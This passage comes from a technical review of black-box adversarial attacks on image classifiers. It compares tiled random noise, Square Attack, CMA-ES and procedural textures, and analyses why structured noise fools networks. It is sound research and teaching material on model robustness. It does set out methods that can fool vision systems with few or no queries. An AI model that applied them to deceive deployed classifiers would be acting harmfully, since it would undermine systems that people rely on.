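| Discrete diagonal CMA-ES, 30 tiles | 97.7%, 98.8%, 99.5% | 424, 417, 211 | 20, 20, 2 |
| Square Attack | 99.7%, 100%, 100% | 197, 73, 31 | 24, 11, 1 |

Square Attack's average query counts are two to seven times lower than the discrete method's. The medians are much closer, and on InceptionV3 the discrete method's is slightly lower, at 20 queries against 24. Both attacks begin with a random pattern that often works immediately. On VGG16, the starting stripes were enough for at least half the pictures. Square Attack gains most of its advantage on pictures where the starting pattern fails.

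Random variation between runs doesn't explain the difference. Over ten runs with different random seeds, Square Attack averaged 72 queries on ResNet50, with a standard deviation of 2. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, repeated the experiment and got averages of 217, 78 and 31, close to the original figures. Wang also tried placing several squares per query. With 16 squares, the average on InceptionV3 roughly doubled, to 431.

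Square Attack also did better when the attacker chose the target class. Against InceptionV3, it succeeded on every image with an average of 4,584 queries, about 2,100 fewer than CMA-ES.

The opening pattern matters much less when the noise is faint. Andriushchenko and colleagues reran the untargeted attack with ε = 4/255 (about 0.016), which they describe as imperceptible. The attack still fooled ResNet50 on 99.7% of images, but the median number of queries rose from 11 to 213.

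### Query attacks in 2025 and 2026

Square Attack is no longer the most efficient option, but researchers still use it as a standard of comparison. MCG performed best among the score-based attacks that Zheng and colleagues tested. They found that attacks that combine queries with a substitute network, as MCG does, used both queries and noise most efficiently, but an attacker needs a substitute network to run them.

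In 2025 Oe and colleagues compared their superpixel attack with Square Attack and three other older attacks on 19 ImageNet networks, most of them defended. With ε = 4/255 and 1,000 iterations, their attack beat the best of the older ones by 2.1 percentage points on average. They count every misclassified picture as a success, even if the network got it wrong before the attack. For an ordinary ResNet50, they report 47.6% for Square Attack after 100 iterations and 84.6% after 1,000. The network misclassifies about 24% of pictures without an attack, so the success rates on initially correct pictures are nearer 31% and 80%.

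Some attackers see only the final label. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), these label-only attacks need thousands of queries, compared with dozens for the strongest attacks that read scores. Duwe and colleagues built a label-only attack from diagonal CMA-ES. Their better-performing version searches on a grid of 16 by 16 blocks, which it enlarges to cover the picture, much like the tiles of 2019. They allowed it 30,000 queries per picture, though it looks for the smallest perturbation that works rather than one within a fixed size limit.

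Their attack also uses only labels. Unlike scores, labels don't show which candidate is closest to an error while every candidate is still classified correctly. The attack therefore widens its random draws until one fools the network, and only then starts to refine. Even a sophisticated label-only search may depend on a lucky random pattern to start.

A search attack can also work on an image generator's compressed internal representation instead of on pixels. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) includes a version of Square Attack that does this, with up to 60 or 120 queries at each active step of generation.

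Recent proposals for defending against score-based searches include *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026). A defence that only disguises the scores would not stop single-shot noise, because the attacker never reads them. Duwe and colleagues point out that heavy querying can lead an operator to cut off access, but watching for unusual traffic would not stop a single-shot attack either.

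The table below compares the main types of attack. Its query counts cover only the queries an attacker sends to the target while building the perturbation for one picture. Checking the finished picture takes one more query.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Queries to the target | Possible goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot tiled noise | Picture size, noise budget, number of tiles | 0 | Any wrong label |
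| Fast gradient sign method | The network's weights | 0 (one gradient computation) | Any wrong label or a chosen one |
| Projected gradient descent | The network's weights | 0 (many gradient computations) | Any wrong label or a chosen one |
| Transfer attack | A substitute network for the same task | 0 | Any wrong label or a chosen one, less reliably |
| Universal perturbation | A network and sample pictures to build the pattern, then nothing | 0 for each new picture | Any change of label |
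| Score-based search | The target's scores | From a few to thousands | Any wrong label or a chosen one |
| Label-only search | The target's final label | Usually thousands | Any wrong label or a chosen one |

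## How often one random pattern fools a classifier

On VGG16, a single draw of tiled noise with ε = 0.05 turns somewhere between 29% and 50% of correct answers into wrong ones. The range is wide because Meunier and colleagues published their single-shot results only as curves, and their search experiments give only limits. Other groups measured other random patterns more precisely. Vertical stripes fool VGG16 on at least half of pictures, and a typical texture from computer graphics fools InceptionV3 on about 46%, with slightly stronger noise.

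### The 2019 test

Meunier and colleagues ran the single-shot test on all three networks at each of four noise budgets, from 0.01 to 0.1, and plotted the success rate against the number of tiles.

In the graphs, the number of tiles that did the most damage was about the same for all three networks and at every noise level, so an attacker can choose a grid without knowing which network will classify the image. InceptionV3 was the hardest of the three to fool.

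The paper doesn't report exact values, error bars or repeat draws. The missing error bars matter little. If the test used 10,000 pictures, as the main search tests did, a success rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about one percentage point either way. With 1,000 pictures, the margin would be about three points. Each picture also gets its own pattern, so one unusually good or bad draw can't distort the average.

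With only one random pattern tested per picture, a success rate of 40% could mean that every picture has a 40% chance of fooling the network, or that 40% of pictures fool it under almost any pattern and the rest never do. Testing several patterns on each picture would have helped distinguish these cases.

### What the searches imply about a single draw

The discrete search with 30 tiles per side fooled VGG16 on 99.5% of pictures, with a median of two queries. The first two queries are random draws, so two random draws were enough for at least half of those pictures, or 49.75% of the total.

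Let p_i be the chance that one draw fools the network on picture i. The average of p_i over all pictures, written p̄, is the single-shot success rate. Two draws both fail on picture i with probability (1 − p_i)², so

average of (1 − p_i)² ≤ 0.5025.

The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so (1 − p̄)² ≤ 0.5025 too, which gives p̄ ≥ 0.29. The same median also implies that p̄ is at most about 0.5, because the median would have been one query if the first draw had accounted for more than half of the successes.

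The true figure is probably well above the lower limit of 29%. That limit would be exact only if every picture were equally easy to flip, and pictures differ widely in this.

The median was 20 queries on both of the other networks, so the same method shows only that one draw works on less than half of pictures. With 50 tiles per side, the median on InceptionV3 was 38 queries. This suggests that 30 tiles per side make a better opening pattern than 50, although the scores may have begun to guide the search by then.

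InceptionV3 and ResNet50 tied at 20 queries, which is odd because InceptionV3 resisted single draws best. Other experiments are consistent with the single-shot graphs. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* reports tiled searches by three optimisers on 10,000 pictures. All three needed the most queries on InceptionV3 and the fewest on VGG16. The fastest optimiser needed a median of 120 queries on InceptionV3, 70 on ResNet50 and 10 on VGG16.

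That paper is the closest to a later replication, but it covers only searches. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2019 test, with one random tiled pattern per picture and the success rates in a table. This is a pity, since the test only requires running each picture through the network twice, with and without the noise.

### Stripes

Square Attack's first query tests only its random vertical stripes, so it is a single-shot attack. On VGG16, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Square Attack needed a median of one query and never failed, so the stripes alone must have fooled the network on at least half of the pictures it had originally classified correctly.

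At VGG16's usual accuracy, about 730 of the 1,000 pictures in the test would have been such pictures. The share for ImageNet as a whole could therefore be a few points below half. Stripes look slightly stronger than 30 by 30 tiles on this network, with a median of one query against two, but success rates of 51% and 49% on the first query could produce that difference.

On ResNet50 and InceptionV3 the medians were 11 and 24 queries, so the opening stripes alone fooled each network on less than half of the pictures. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried the attack on three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels to cover a wider area, and the medians were 6, 7 and 12 queries. The attack usually needs few queries after the opening stripes, but VGG16 is the only network in these tests that the stripes alone fooled on more than half of the pictures.

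To see how much the opening pattern matters, they swapped it for others on ResNet50 and left the rest of the attack alone.

| Opening pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |
| Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Randomly placed squares | 90 | 20 |
| Pixel noise | 91 | 26 |

All three patterns with some structure have better medians than pixel noise, though the squares are only slightly better. These medians probably understate how much the patterns differ as single-shot attacks, because the search soon covers the picture with squares whatever pattern it starts from.

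Another version of the experiment removes this complication by changing the same number of pixels scattered at random, rather than a square, at each step, with a separate sign for each pixel value. The median number of queries was 48 after a striped opening and 132 after pixel noise, but the averages were nearly equal, at 401 and 393. Starting with stripes saved many queries on the easier pictures, but apparently none on the hard ones.

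With the fainter noise of ε = 4/255, VGG16's median rose from one query to 115, and InceptionV3's rose from 24 to 391. The stripes alone no longer fooled VGG16 on half of the pictures, and the proportion was probably much lower, since the rest of the attack took so many queries to reach half.

The 2025 paper provides a partial check on the VGG16 result. Its version of the attack laid 50 random squares over the stripes and clipped the sum to the noise budget. For two of its optimisers, successful attacks on VGG16 again took a median of one query, but the optimisers failed on 14.9% and 17.7% of pictures. The first pattern therefore fooled the network on at least half of the remaining pictures, which is about 43% and 41% of all pictures.

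### Textures from computer graphics

*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and colleagues, 2018) gives the most detailed figures. It tests Perlin noise and Gabor noise, two kinds of pattern that film and game artists use to draw clouds, marble and other natural surfaces. A short program can generate either from a handful of settings. As with tiled noise, the attacker needs no access to the network.

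Perlin noise starts from a grid laid over the picture, with an arrow pointing in a random direction at each grid corner. For any point in the picture, the program does the following:

1. Find the four corners of the grid square that contains the point.
2. For each corner, multiply the corner's arrow by the offset from the corner to the point (a dot product). The result is positive if the arrow points towards the point and negative if it points away.
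3. Blend the four results smoothly, giving nearer corners more weight.

The program can add finer copies of the pattern on top. Co and colleagues then put the total S(x, y) through a sine function, sin(2πφ · S(x, y)), which turns soft blotches into winding light and dark stripes. A larger φ makes more stripes.

Gabor noise scatters many copies of one small striped patch at random points and adds them up. The patch is a wave that fades with distance from its centre:

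g(x, y) = e^(−πσ²(x² + y²)) · cos[(2π/λ)(x cos ω + y sin ω)].

Here λ is the width of one light-and-dark cycle, ω is the direction of the wave, and σ controls how quickly the wave fades. Another setting mixes in patches with other orientations.

Co and colleagues made 1,000 patterns of each kind with randomly chosen settings, plus 10,000 patterns of ordinary pixel noise. They added every pattern to the same 5,000 ImageNet pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 16 grey levels out of 255, or about 0.063 of the full range. In one example, a network labels a cat "tabby" with 71% confidence, but labels it "shower curtain" after a pattern is added.

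The table below gives the error rates for InceptionV3. Each row covers patterns of one kind, ranked by the error rate each caused, so the median column describes a typical pattern.

| Noise | Weakest pattern | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Strongest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin | 26.4% | 47.2% | 57.7% | 63.7% | 73.2% |
| Gabor | 24.7% | 39.9% | 49.1% | 53.3% | 61.8% |
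| Pixel noise | 26.0% | 26.8% | 27.0% | 27.1% | 27.9% |

These are shares of all pictures, including the 22.3% that InceptionV3 misclassified without any noise. To compare them with the success rates used elsewhere, suppose that every clean error remains an error under noise. The success rate is then

(error under noise − 22.3%) / (100% − 22.3%).

For the median Perlin pattern this gives 35.4 / 77.7, or about 46%. The rate is 34% for the median Gabor pattern and 6% for pixel noise. If noise corrects a few of the clean errors, the true success rates are higher. For example, if it corrects one in ten, Perlin noise succeeds on 48% of initially correct pictures and pixel noise on 9%, which is a proportionally larger increase for the weaker attack.

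The gap between 46% and 6% is the clearest evidence of how much a random pattern's arrangement matters. Both kinds of noise stay within the same budget, and pixel noise uses all of it on every pixel value, except where values are clipped. But the comparison doesn't involve tiles, and its ε is a quarter larger than the usual 0.05, so 46% is not an estimate of the 2019 result for InceptionV3.

The types of noise also differ in how much results vary from one pattern to another. The weakest and strongest of the 10,000 pixel noise patterns were less than two percentage points apart in how often they fooled the classifier, while Perlin patterns ranged over almost 47 points. Most samples of pixel noise are much alike, whereas Perlin and Gabor noise each include patterns that look quite different from one another, some of which hardly work at all.

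Band width explains part of that spread. Gabor noise caused more errors on every network when its bands were wider, with a correlation of at least 0.52 between λ and the error rate. With Perlin noise, however, tighter bands generally caused more errors on normally trained networks.

An attacker who drew a good pattern could reuse it on other networks. The strongest Perlin pattern on InceptionV3 produced error rates of 86.7% on VGG19 and 77.4% on ResNet50, which the same conversion turns into success rates of about 81% and 70%. Its success rate was lower, about 48%, on Inception-ResNet-v2, a more accurate relative of InceptionV3. But this was the best of 1,000 patterns, so an attacker with one draw and no feedback can't expect to get it.

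The wrong labels mostly varied. For about 80% of Perlin patterns, the most common wrong label appeared on no more than a tenth of pictures. "Brain coral", "maze" and "shower curtain" turned up often, so the networks sometimes seem to have recognised the texture itself. The strongest Gabor pattern on InceptionV3 was an extreme case, with "window screen" making up 37.8% of its errors. Another Gabor pattern was almost as strong, but its most common wrong label, "quilt", made up only 6% of its errors.

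### A noise budget closer to 0.05

The same group (Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2019) ran a smaller test in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, with a budget of 12 grey levels, or about 0.047. They again used 5,000 pictures and 1,000 patterns of each kind, but this time they counted how often the noise changed the network's answer, whether or not the original answer was right.

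| Network | Labels changed by the median Gabor pattern | Labels changed by median pixel noise |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 34.9% | 13.2% |
| ResNet50 | 46.8% | 25.8% |
| VGG19 | 55.5% | 21.0% |

Under Gabor noise, the networks rank in the usual order, with InceptionV3 the hardest to fool, then ResNet50, then the VGG network. Pixel noise reverses the last two, changing more labels on ResNet50 than on VGG19. A network's resistance to one kind of noise is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to another.

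A changed label is easier to get than a success in the 2019 sense. Pixel noise at 0.047 changed 13.2% of InceptionV3's labels, yet in the earlier test pixel noise at 0.063 raised its error rate by only 4.7 points. Different software could explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from pictures the network had already got wrong, where the noise swapped one wrong answer for another or produced the right one. The Gabor figures must include some of these changes too, so the success rates on initially correct pictures are probably lower than the table suggests.

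Fainter pixel noise can look even more harmless. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) tested unstructured random noise with up to ten times the Euclidean length of a successful adversarial perturbation. Across 2,000 draws, the noise caused errors on at most 2.5% of pictures with VGG19 and ResNet50, although over 93% of the pictures had an adversarial perturbation that changed pixel values by less than 0.1. The noise has no fixed equivalent on the ε scale because its length depended on the length of an attack. It was probably much weaker than 16 grey levels, since optimised attacks tend to be short.

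Designed patterns can do better than random ones. Zhang and colleagues' repeated circles reached an average success rate of 88.67% across ten networks, with some help from an initial blurring step. The rate rose quickly as the number of repeats increased to four in each direction, then levelled off.

### Some pictures fail repeatedly and others hardly ever

Meunier and colleagues included random search among their baselines. It draws a new tiled pattern for every query without using the scores from earlier queries. On InceptionV3, it succeeded on 38% of images within 10,000 queries, and those successes took a median of five or six queries.

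These figures can both be right only if some pictures are more vulnerable than others. If all were equally vulnerable, a median of six queries would imply that each draw has about an 11% chance of success, and 100 draws would fool the network on virtually every picture. A success rate of 38% after 10,000 draws would instead imply a chance of about 1 in 21,000 per draw, and the median among successes would be around 4,400 queries.

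The images must vary widely in how many random patterns it takes to fool the classifier. For some, a few patterns are enough, while for most of the others, thousands fail. Only a minority can fall in between, because otherwise successes would have continued throughout the 10,000 queries and raised the median.

The 38% is too low for tiled noise as defined here, because the draws were weaker than a full +ε or −ε on each tile. If the search put standard normal random numbers through the tanh function, as in the continuous method, the average change would have been a little over half of ε. The discrete search, which does use the full budget, fooled InceptionV3 on about 49% of pictures within 20 queries, although the earlier queries may have improved its later guesses. Full-strength noise can evidently fool the classifier on pictures where weaker noise fails no matter how many times the attacker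 tries.

Averages from the stripe experiments suggest a similar split. One of the two optimisers with a median of one query on VGG16 averaged 2,035 queries over its successful attacks. If half of those attacks took one query, the other half averaged about 4,000.

For each picture, Co and colleagues calculated what share of the 1,000 Gabor patterns changed the label, then ranked the pictures by that share.

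| Network | A quarter of pictures are at or below | Half are at or below | A quarter are at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.3% | 19.8% | 65.6% |
| ResNet50 | 7.0% | 45.1% | 84.6% |
| VGG19 | 18.4% | 60.2% | 90.0% |

On InceptionV3, a quarter of pictures changed label under at most 3 of the 1,000 patterns, and another quarter changed label under at least 656. A histogram of the share of patterns that changed each picture's label has two peaks, near zero and near 100%, with the remaining pictures spread fairly evenly between them. Under pixel noise, about 60% of pictures hardly ever changed label on any of the three networks.

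The 2018 experiments with Perlin and Gabor noise also produced two peaks, but the upper one is harder to interpret. Co and colleagues compared each prediction with the true label, so a picture that InceptionV3 misclassified both with and without noise counted as highly sensitive, even if the predicted label never changed. InceptionV3 misclassified more than a fifth of the pictures without noise, which would create an upper peak on its own. The later test is better evidence because it counted only changes in the predicted label and still produced two peaks.

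Pictures that are vulnerable to one pattern also tend to be vulnerable to others. Across the 5,000 pictures, sensitivity to Perlin noise and sensitivity to Gabor noise had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.92 on each network. Pictures that the networks misclassify even without noise raise these correlations, but the agreement is still high for two textures that look so different. Correlations between networks were lower, at 0.56 to 0.81 for ResNet50 and VGG19 with the other models, so a picture that is safe with one network may not be safe with another.

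Retries make the differences between pictures easier to see. In the 2018 experiments, Co and colleagues also counted the pictures on which at least one pattern caused an error. The figures below convert those counts to shares of the pictures that were classified correctly before any pattern was added. The conversion is safer here than for a single draw, because it only assumes that each picture misclassified without a pattern is also misclassified with at least one of the many patterns.

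| Network | Any of 10,000 pixel-noise patterns | Any of 1,000 Gabor patterns | Any of 1,000 Perlin patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 39% | 97% | 98% |
| ResNet50 | 40% | 95% | 95% |
| InceptionV3 | 32% | 86% | 92% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 23% | 76% | 84% |

One typical draw of pixel noise fools InceptionV3 on about 6% of the pictures it normally classifies correctly. If every picture had the same 6% chance on each draw, 100 draws would fool it on 99.8% of them, but 10,000 draws fooled it on only 32%. Perlin noise went from 46% with one typical pattern to 92% with the whole set. Perlin patterns vary much more than pixel noise, so a picture that is still classified correctly under wide bands may be misclassified under narrow ones. Repeated draws from a fixed tile grid vary less than Perlin patterns, so an attacker retrying with tiled noise might do better to change the number of tiles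 as well as the signs.

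## Why blocks of constant noise do more damage than pixel noise

A network's loss tends to respond similarly to changes in neighbouring pixels. If an attacker shifts a block of pixels together, the effects on the loss largely add up, whereas those of separate random shifts mostly cancel out. This is the simplest explanation for the strength of tiled noise, and most of the evidence supports it. It explains less well why InceptionV3 is more resistant than the other two networks.

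### Why pixel noise rarely lines up with the gradient

The input gradient points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so a perturbation of a given length does more damage the more closely it aligns with the gradient. Cosine similarity measures this alignment. It is the dot product of two arrays divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

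Random pixel noise is usually almost perpendicular to the gradient because a picture has so many values. In two dimensions, a random direction has a one in four chance of falling within 45 degrees of a chosen direction, but for a picture with d values, the typical cosine between a random perturbation and the gradient is only about 1/√d. For InceptionV3's 268,203 values, that is 0.0019, or about a tenth of a degree from a right angle. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this is why training a network on pictures with pixel noise does little to protect it from adversarial examples.

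In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) compared the length of random noise needed to change a picture's label with the length of the smallest change that does so. Let r be the length of that smallest change, measured as the Euclidean distance from the picture to the nearest point where its label changes. If the boundary between labels is flat, noise in a random direction typically has to be about √d · r long to cross it, where d is the number of input dimensions. For the ImageNet networks they used, √d is roughly 400. They proved similar bounds for boundaries with small curvature.

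They also studied semi-random noise, where the attacker gets m random directions and may combine them in the most damaging way. The length needed then falls to about √(d/m) · r, which is only ten times the length r of the best possible perturbation when m is 1% of d. For m between 1% and 100% of d, the formula was accurate to within 4% on average for VGG-F and VGG-19, using 1,000 pictures per network.

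Tiled noise on a 50 by 50 grid has 7,500 directions, but a single-shot attacker picks a random combination of them instead of searching for the best one. If the 7,500 directions were themselves random, the result would be no different from any other random direction. For tiled noise to beat pixel noise, the tiles must therefore contain more of the gradient than a random set of directions would.

Fawzi and colleagues also tried a non-random set of directions, made of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions. A combination of these too faint to see changed a picture's label to "pineapple", but they had optimised it.

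### Neighbouring pixels have similar gradients

Ilyas and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradient and its tile-averaged version. The mean over 5,000 ImageNet pictures stayed "relatively high" even for large tiles. If neighbouring gradient entries had been unrelated, averaging over tiles 6 pixels wide would have reduced the similarity to about 0.17.

Researchers also tested how much of the gradient an attacker needs to know. In a single-step attack with ε = 0.05, they used the correct gradient sign for a randomly chosen 20% of the pixel values and a random sign for the rest. This made the network misclassify more than 60% of 1,000 random ImageNet pictures. About half of the random signs were correct by chance, so roughly 60% of all the signs were correct.

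That result shows that an attacker needs only a small part of the gradient, but random noise typically matches much less. With pixel noise, the share of correct signs is 50%, give or take about 0.1 percentage points. Tiled noise with 7,500 random signs would still get 50%, give or take 0.6 points, even if all the gradient entries within each tile had the same sign. A typical lucky draw of tiled noise is thus comparable to knowing about 1% of the signs, not 20%. When such a draw succeeds, the image must have needed a much smaller push.

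### How much tiling helps, to first order

The following calculation is original to this reference. It treats the loss near the original picture as a weighted sum of the pixel values, so a perturbation τ changes the loss by the dot product g · τ, where g is the input gradient. This first-order approximation ignores how the gradient changes as the picture changes. The calculation also ignores clipping.

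With pixel noise, each value contributes +εg_i or −εg_i at random. The average change in the loss is zero, and because the signs are independent, the variances add up:

standard deviation with pixel noise = ε · √(Σ g_i²) = ε‖g‖,

where ‖g‖ is the Euclidean length of the gradient.

With tiles k pixels wide, all k² entries in a tile share a sign, so what counts is their sum. If G_T is the sum for tile T, with each colour counted separately, the standard deviation is ε · √(Σ G_T²). Now let ḡ be the tile-averaged gradient, which equals G_T/k² at every pixel in the tile. Its squared length is Σ k² · (G_T/k²)² = Σ G_T²/k², so

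standard deviation with tiled noise = εk‖ḡ‖.

The last step uses the cosine c between g and ḡ. The dot product of a gradient with its own tile average is ‖ḡ‖², which makes c equal to ‖ḡ‖/‖g‖. Therefore

standard deviation with tiled noise = εkc‖g‖.

Tiling multiplies the typical change in the loss by kc, so it helps when kc exceeds 1. The best tile width is the one that maximizes kc. Wider tiles increase k but usually lower c, because they average over gradient entries that have less in common.

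A single tile of 2 by 2 pixels shows how this works.

| Gradient entries | Spread with pixel noise | Spread with one shared sign | c | kc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2, 1 | 4.24ε | 8ε | 0.94 | 1.89 |
| 3, −1, 2, 0 | 3.74ε | 4ε | 0.53 | 1.07 |
| 3, −2, 2, −3 | 5.10ε | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sharing a sign across the tile nearly doubles the effect when the entries agree, but if they cancel exactly, the tile has no effect and pixel noise would have been better.

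With 50 tiles per side, tiling helps if c is above 0.17 on InceptionV3's images, or above 0.22 on the smaller images of ResNet50 and VGG16, where the tiles are narrower. With 30 tiles per side, the thresholds are 0.10 and 0.13. A cosine that Ilyas and colleagues would call relatively high should easily exceed all four thresholds, but their published curve is an average over images, so it can't replace measuring kc on each network.

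The formula also shows why a modest gain can raise the success rate a lot. The same algebra applies to the gap between the correct label's score and a rival label's score, which the noise has to close. The noise changes this gap by the sum of thousands of small random terms, so the change roughly follows a normal distribution. The table below gives the chance that one draw of noise closes the gap, with the gap measured in standard deviations of its change under pixel noise.

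| Gap to close | Pixel noise | Tiled noise with kc = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 16% |
| 6 | 0.0000001% | 2.3% |
| 15 | practically 0 | 0.00003% |

For a gap of 3, tripling the spread makes the attack about 120 times more likely to succeed. Pictures with a gap of 15 are safe from both kinds of noise. This fits the earlier finding that many pictures keep their label through thousands of draws while others lose it almost at once.

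The first-order approximation doesn't fully explain the results for the most vulnerable pictures, however. Under it, if a pattern narrows the gap to a rival label, the same pattern with light and dark swapped widens the gap by the same amount, so no more than half of all draws could succeed against a single rival. Yet in Co and colleagues' tests of Gabor noise, a quarter of pictures changed label on VGG19 under at least 90% of patterns. There might be several rival labels, with a pattern favouring one and its reverse favouring another. The network might also react to the texture regardless of which parts are light or dark, which a first-order formula can't represent. Labels such as "window screen" make this second explanation plausible.

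### What convolutional filters do with squares

Andriushchenko and colleagues gave a different argument for squares, based on how convolutional filters work. Suppose an attacker may change only a limited number of pixels. A filter's output can change most when the attacker can change every pixel under the filter, since each pixel contributes up to ε times the size of its weight. The attacker should therefore choose a shape that completely covers the filter in as many positions as possible.

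The best shape is provably a square, or as close to one as the number of pixels allows. For example, with 36 pixels and a 3 by 3 filter, a 6 by 6 square completely covers the filter in 16 positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle in 14, a 3 by 12 rectangle in 10 and a 2 by 18 rectangle in none. Scattered pixels also never completely cover the filter if no nine of them form a 3 by 3 block.

An experiment on ResNet50 compared different update shapes in Square Attack, with ε = 0.05 and the usual striped initialization. Each update changed a similar number of pixels.

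| Shape of each update | Signs | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | One per colour | 73 | 11 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | 93 | 16 |
| Square | Separate for every pixel value | 153 | 15 |
| Scattered pixels | One per colour | 339 | 53 |

Squares needed about a fifth fewer queries than rectangles and less than a quarter as many as scattered pixels. Keeping the pixels together reduced the number of queries even when each pixel had its own sign, and giving them all the same sign halved the average number of queries again.

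This is good evidence about how to search, but it doesn't transfer directly to the single-shot attack. Tiled noise and pixel noise both change the whole picture, so both fully cover every filter position, and coverage can't explain why one does more damage. They differ in whether the pixels under a filter move in the same direction, and whether that matters depends on the filter's weights.

Constant noise inside tiles changes the output of the Sobel edge filter only at the borders between tiles. A filter that averages nine pixels passes on the full shift inside a tile but shrinks pixel noise to a third, because the positive and negative shifts partly cancel. The table below gives the typical size (root mean square) of each filter's response over a whole picture, calculated for one colour channel.

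| Filter, 3 by 3 | Pixel noise | Tiles 6 pixels wide | Vertical stripes 1 pixel wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.33ε | 0.85ε | 0.58ε |
| Sobel, vertical edges | 3.46ε | 3.06ε | 5.66ε |
| Sobel, horizontal edges | 3.46ε | 3.06ε | 0 |

Tiles should do no more damage than pixel noise to a network that relies only on small edge filters. If filters explain the difference, the averaging must be responsible, and it can happen after the first layer. Kim, Kawano and colleagues proved in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) that averaging n values reduces the variance of independent noise by a factor of n. When they replaced the max pooling near the start of ResNet-50 with average pooling, accuracy on noisy pictures rose on all five datasets tested, for example from 27.3% to 43.1% on photographs of aircraft. The same averaging leaves a constant block unchanged, as long as the block is bigger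 than the area averaged.

### Which frequencies the noise contains

An image can also be described as a sum of waves. Its Fourier transform gives the strength of each wave. A wave's frequency is the number of light-and-dark cycles across the image. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and shade, and high frequencies describe fine detail.

Pixel noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies. Tiled noise is constant within each tile, so most of its energy is at low frequencies. On a 299-pixel picture with 50 tiles per side, about 83% of the energy is below 50 cycles per picture both horizontally and vertically, compared with 11% for pixel noise. With n tiles per side, most of the energy is below n cycles per picture, whatever the picture's size in pixels.

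*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) has perhaps the closest test of whether shifting random noise to lower frequencies is enough to make it more harmful. It compares ordinary random noise on ResNet-50 with random noise built only from low-frequency waves. The low-frequency noise fooled the network far more often, with no gradient or feedback to guide it. This noise had no square tiles or sharp borders, so neither is necessary for the effect.

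*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) tests whether low-frequency attacks work because of the frequencies or because the attacker has fewer numbers to choose. Restricting attacks to different sets of frequencies showed that the low frequencies were responsible. This agrees with the argument above about random directions, although the paper tested optimised attacks on defended networks.

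In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added one wave at a time to every picture in the ImageNet validation set and mapped the error rate for frequencies up to 31 cycles per picture. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Some waves brought its accuracy below 30%, and stronger ones below 10%, while leaving the pictures recognisable to people.

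Their waves were fairly strong. If the stated strength applies to each colour channel, as the description suggests, the weaker set of waves had a Euclidean norm about 40% larger than that of tiled noise with ε = 0.05. An attacker would also need to know which wave to add, whereas tiled noise mixes thousands of them.

The map depends on how the network was trained. Adding random noise to the training pictures made ResNet-50 more robust at higher frequencies but less robust at low ones. AutoAugment, which trains on pictures altered in varied ways, gave the largest robust area around the lowest frequencies.

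For tiles to do more damage than pixel noise, the network has to be more sensitive, per wave, to the frequencies that tiling strengthens than to those it weakens. Sensitivity to nearly every frequency on the map isn't enough, because pixel noise contains all those frequencies too. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) provide evidence for this difference in sensitivity in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*. They took the Fourier transform of the input gradient for 1,000 pictures and added up its power in rings, each covering waves of about the same frequency. The gradients of standard ImageNet networks had power over a wide range of frequencies, peaking in the middle.

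The rings get bigger as the frequency rises, so a ring at 60 cycles contains about twice as many waves as one at 30. If every wave had equal power, the totals would keep rising well past the middle. A peak in the middle means the power per wave is already falling there, so lower frequencies have more power than an equal split would give them.

This is the same effect as the agreement between neighbouring pixels, described in terms of waves. To first order, and assuming the grid doesn't line up with features of the picture, the variance of the change in loss is the sum, over all waves, of the gradient's power times the noise's power. A gradient whose neighbouring entries agree has a lot of low-frequency power, and kc measures the benefit of putting the noise at low frequencies.

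The wave description also gives a reason why there is a best tile size. Larger tiles push the noise towards lower frequencies, and Yin and colleagues found that ResNet-50 tolerates the lowest frequencies well. Beyond some size, then, larger tiles put more of the noise into changes that have little effect on the network's output. If the network's sensitivity kept rising as the frequency fell, the best pattern would be one giant tile that brightens or darkens the whole picture.

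Krishnamachari and colleagues cite contrary evidence from earlier work, in which attacks restricted to low frequencies did not easily fool ordinarily trained ImageNet networks. The disagreement may arise from different definitions of "low". An attack limited to a few cycles per picture would fall in the range that these networks tolerate, whereas 30 or 50 tiles per side also produce much noise at frequencies that harm them.

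### One-pixel stripes as a test

Vertical stripes one pixel wide suggest that the share of energy at low frequencies does not alone determine how often noise fools a network. These stripes vary as fast as possible from left to right and not at all from top to bottom. On a 299-pixel picture, only a third of their energy lies below 50 cycles, compared with 83% for tiled noise, yet they fooled VGG16 at least about as often as 30 by 30 tiles did. Andriushchenko and colleagues linked the effect of stripes to the sensitivity of networks to high frequencies.

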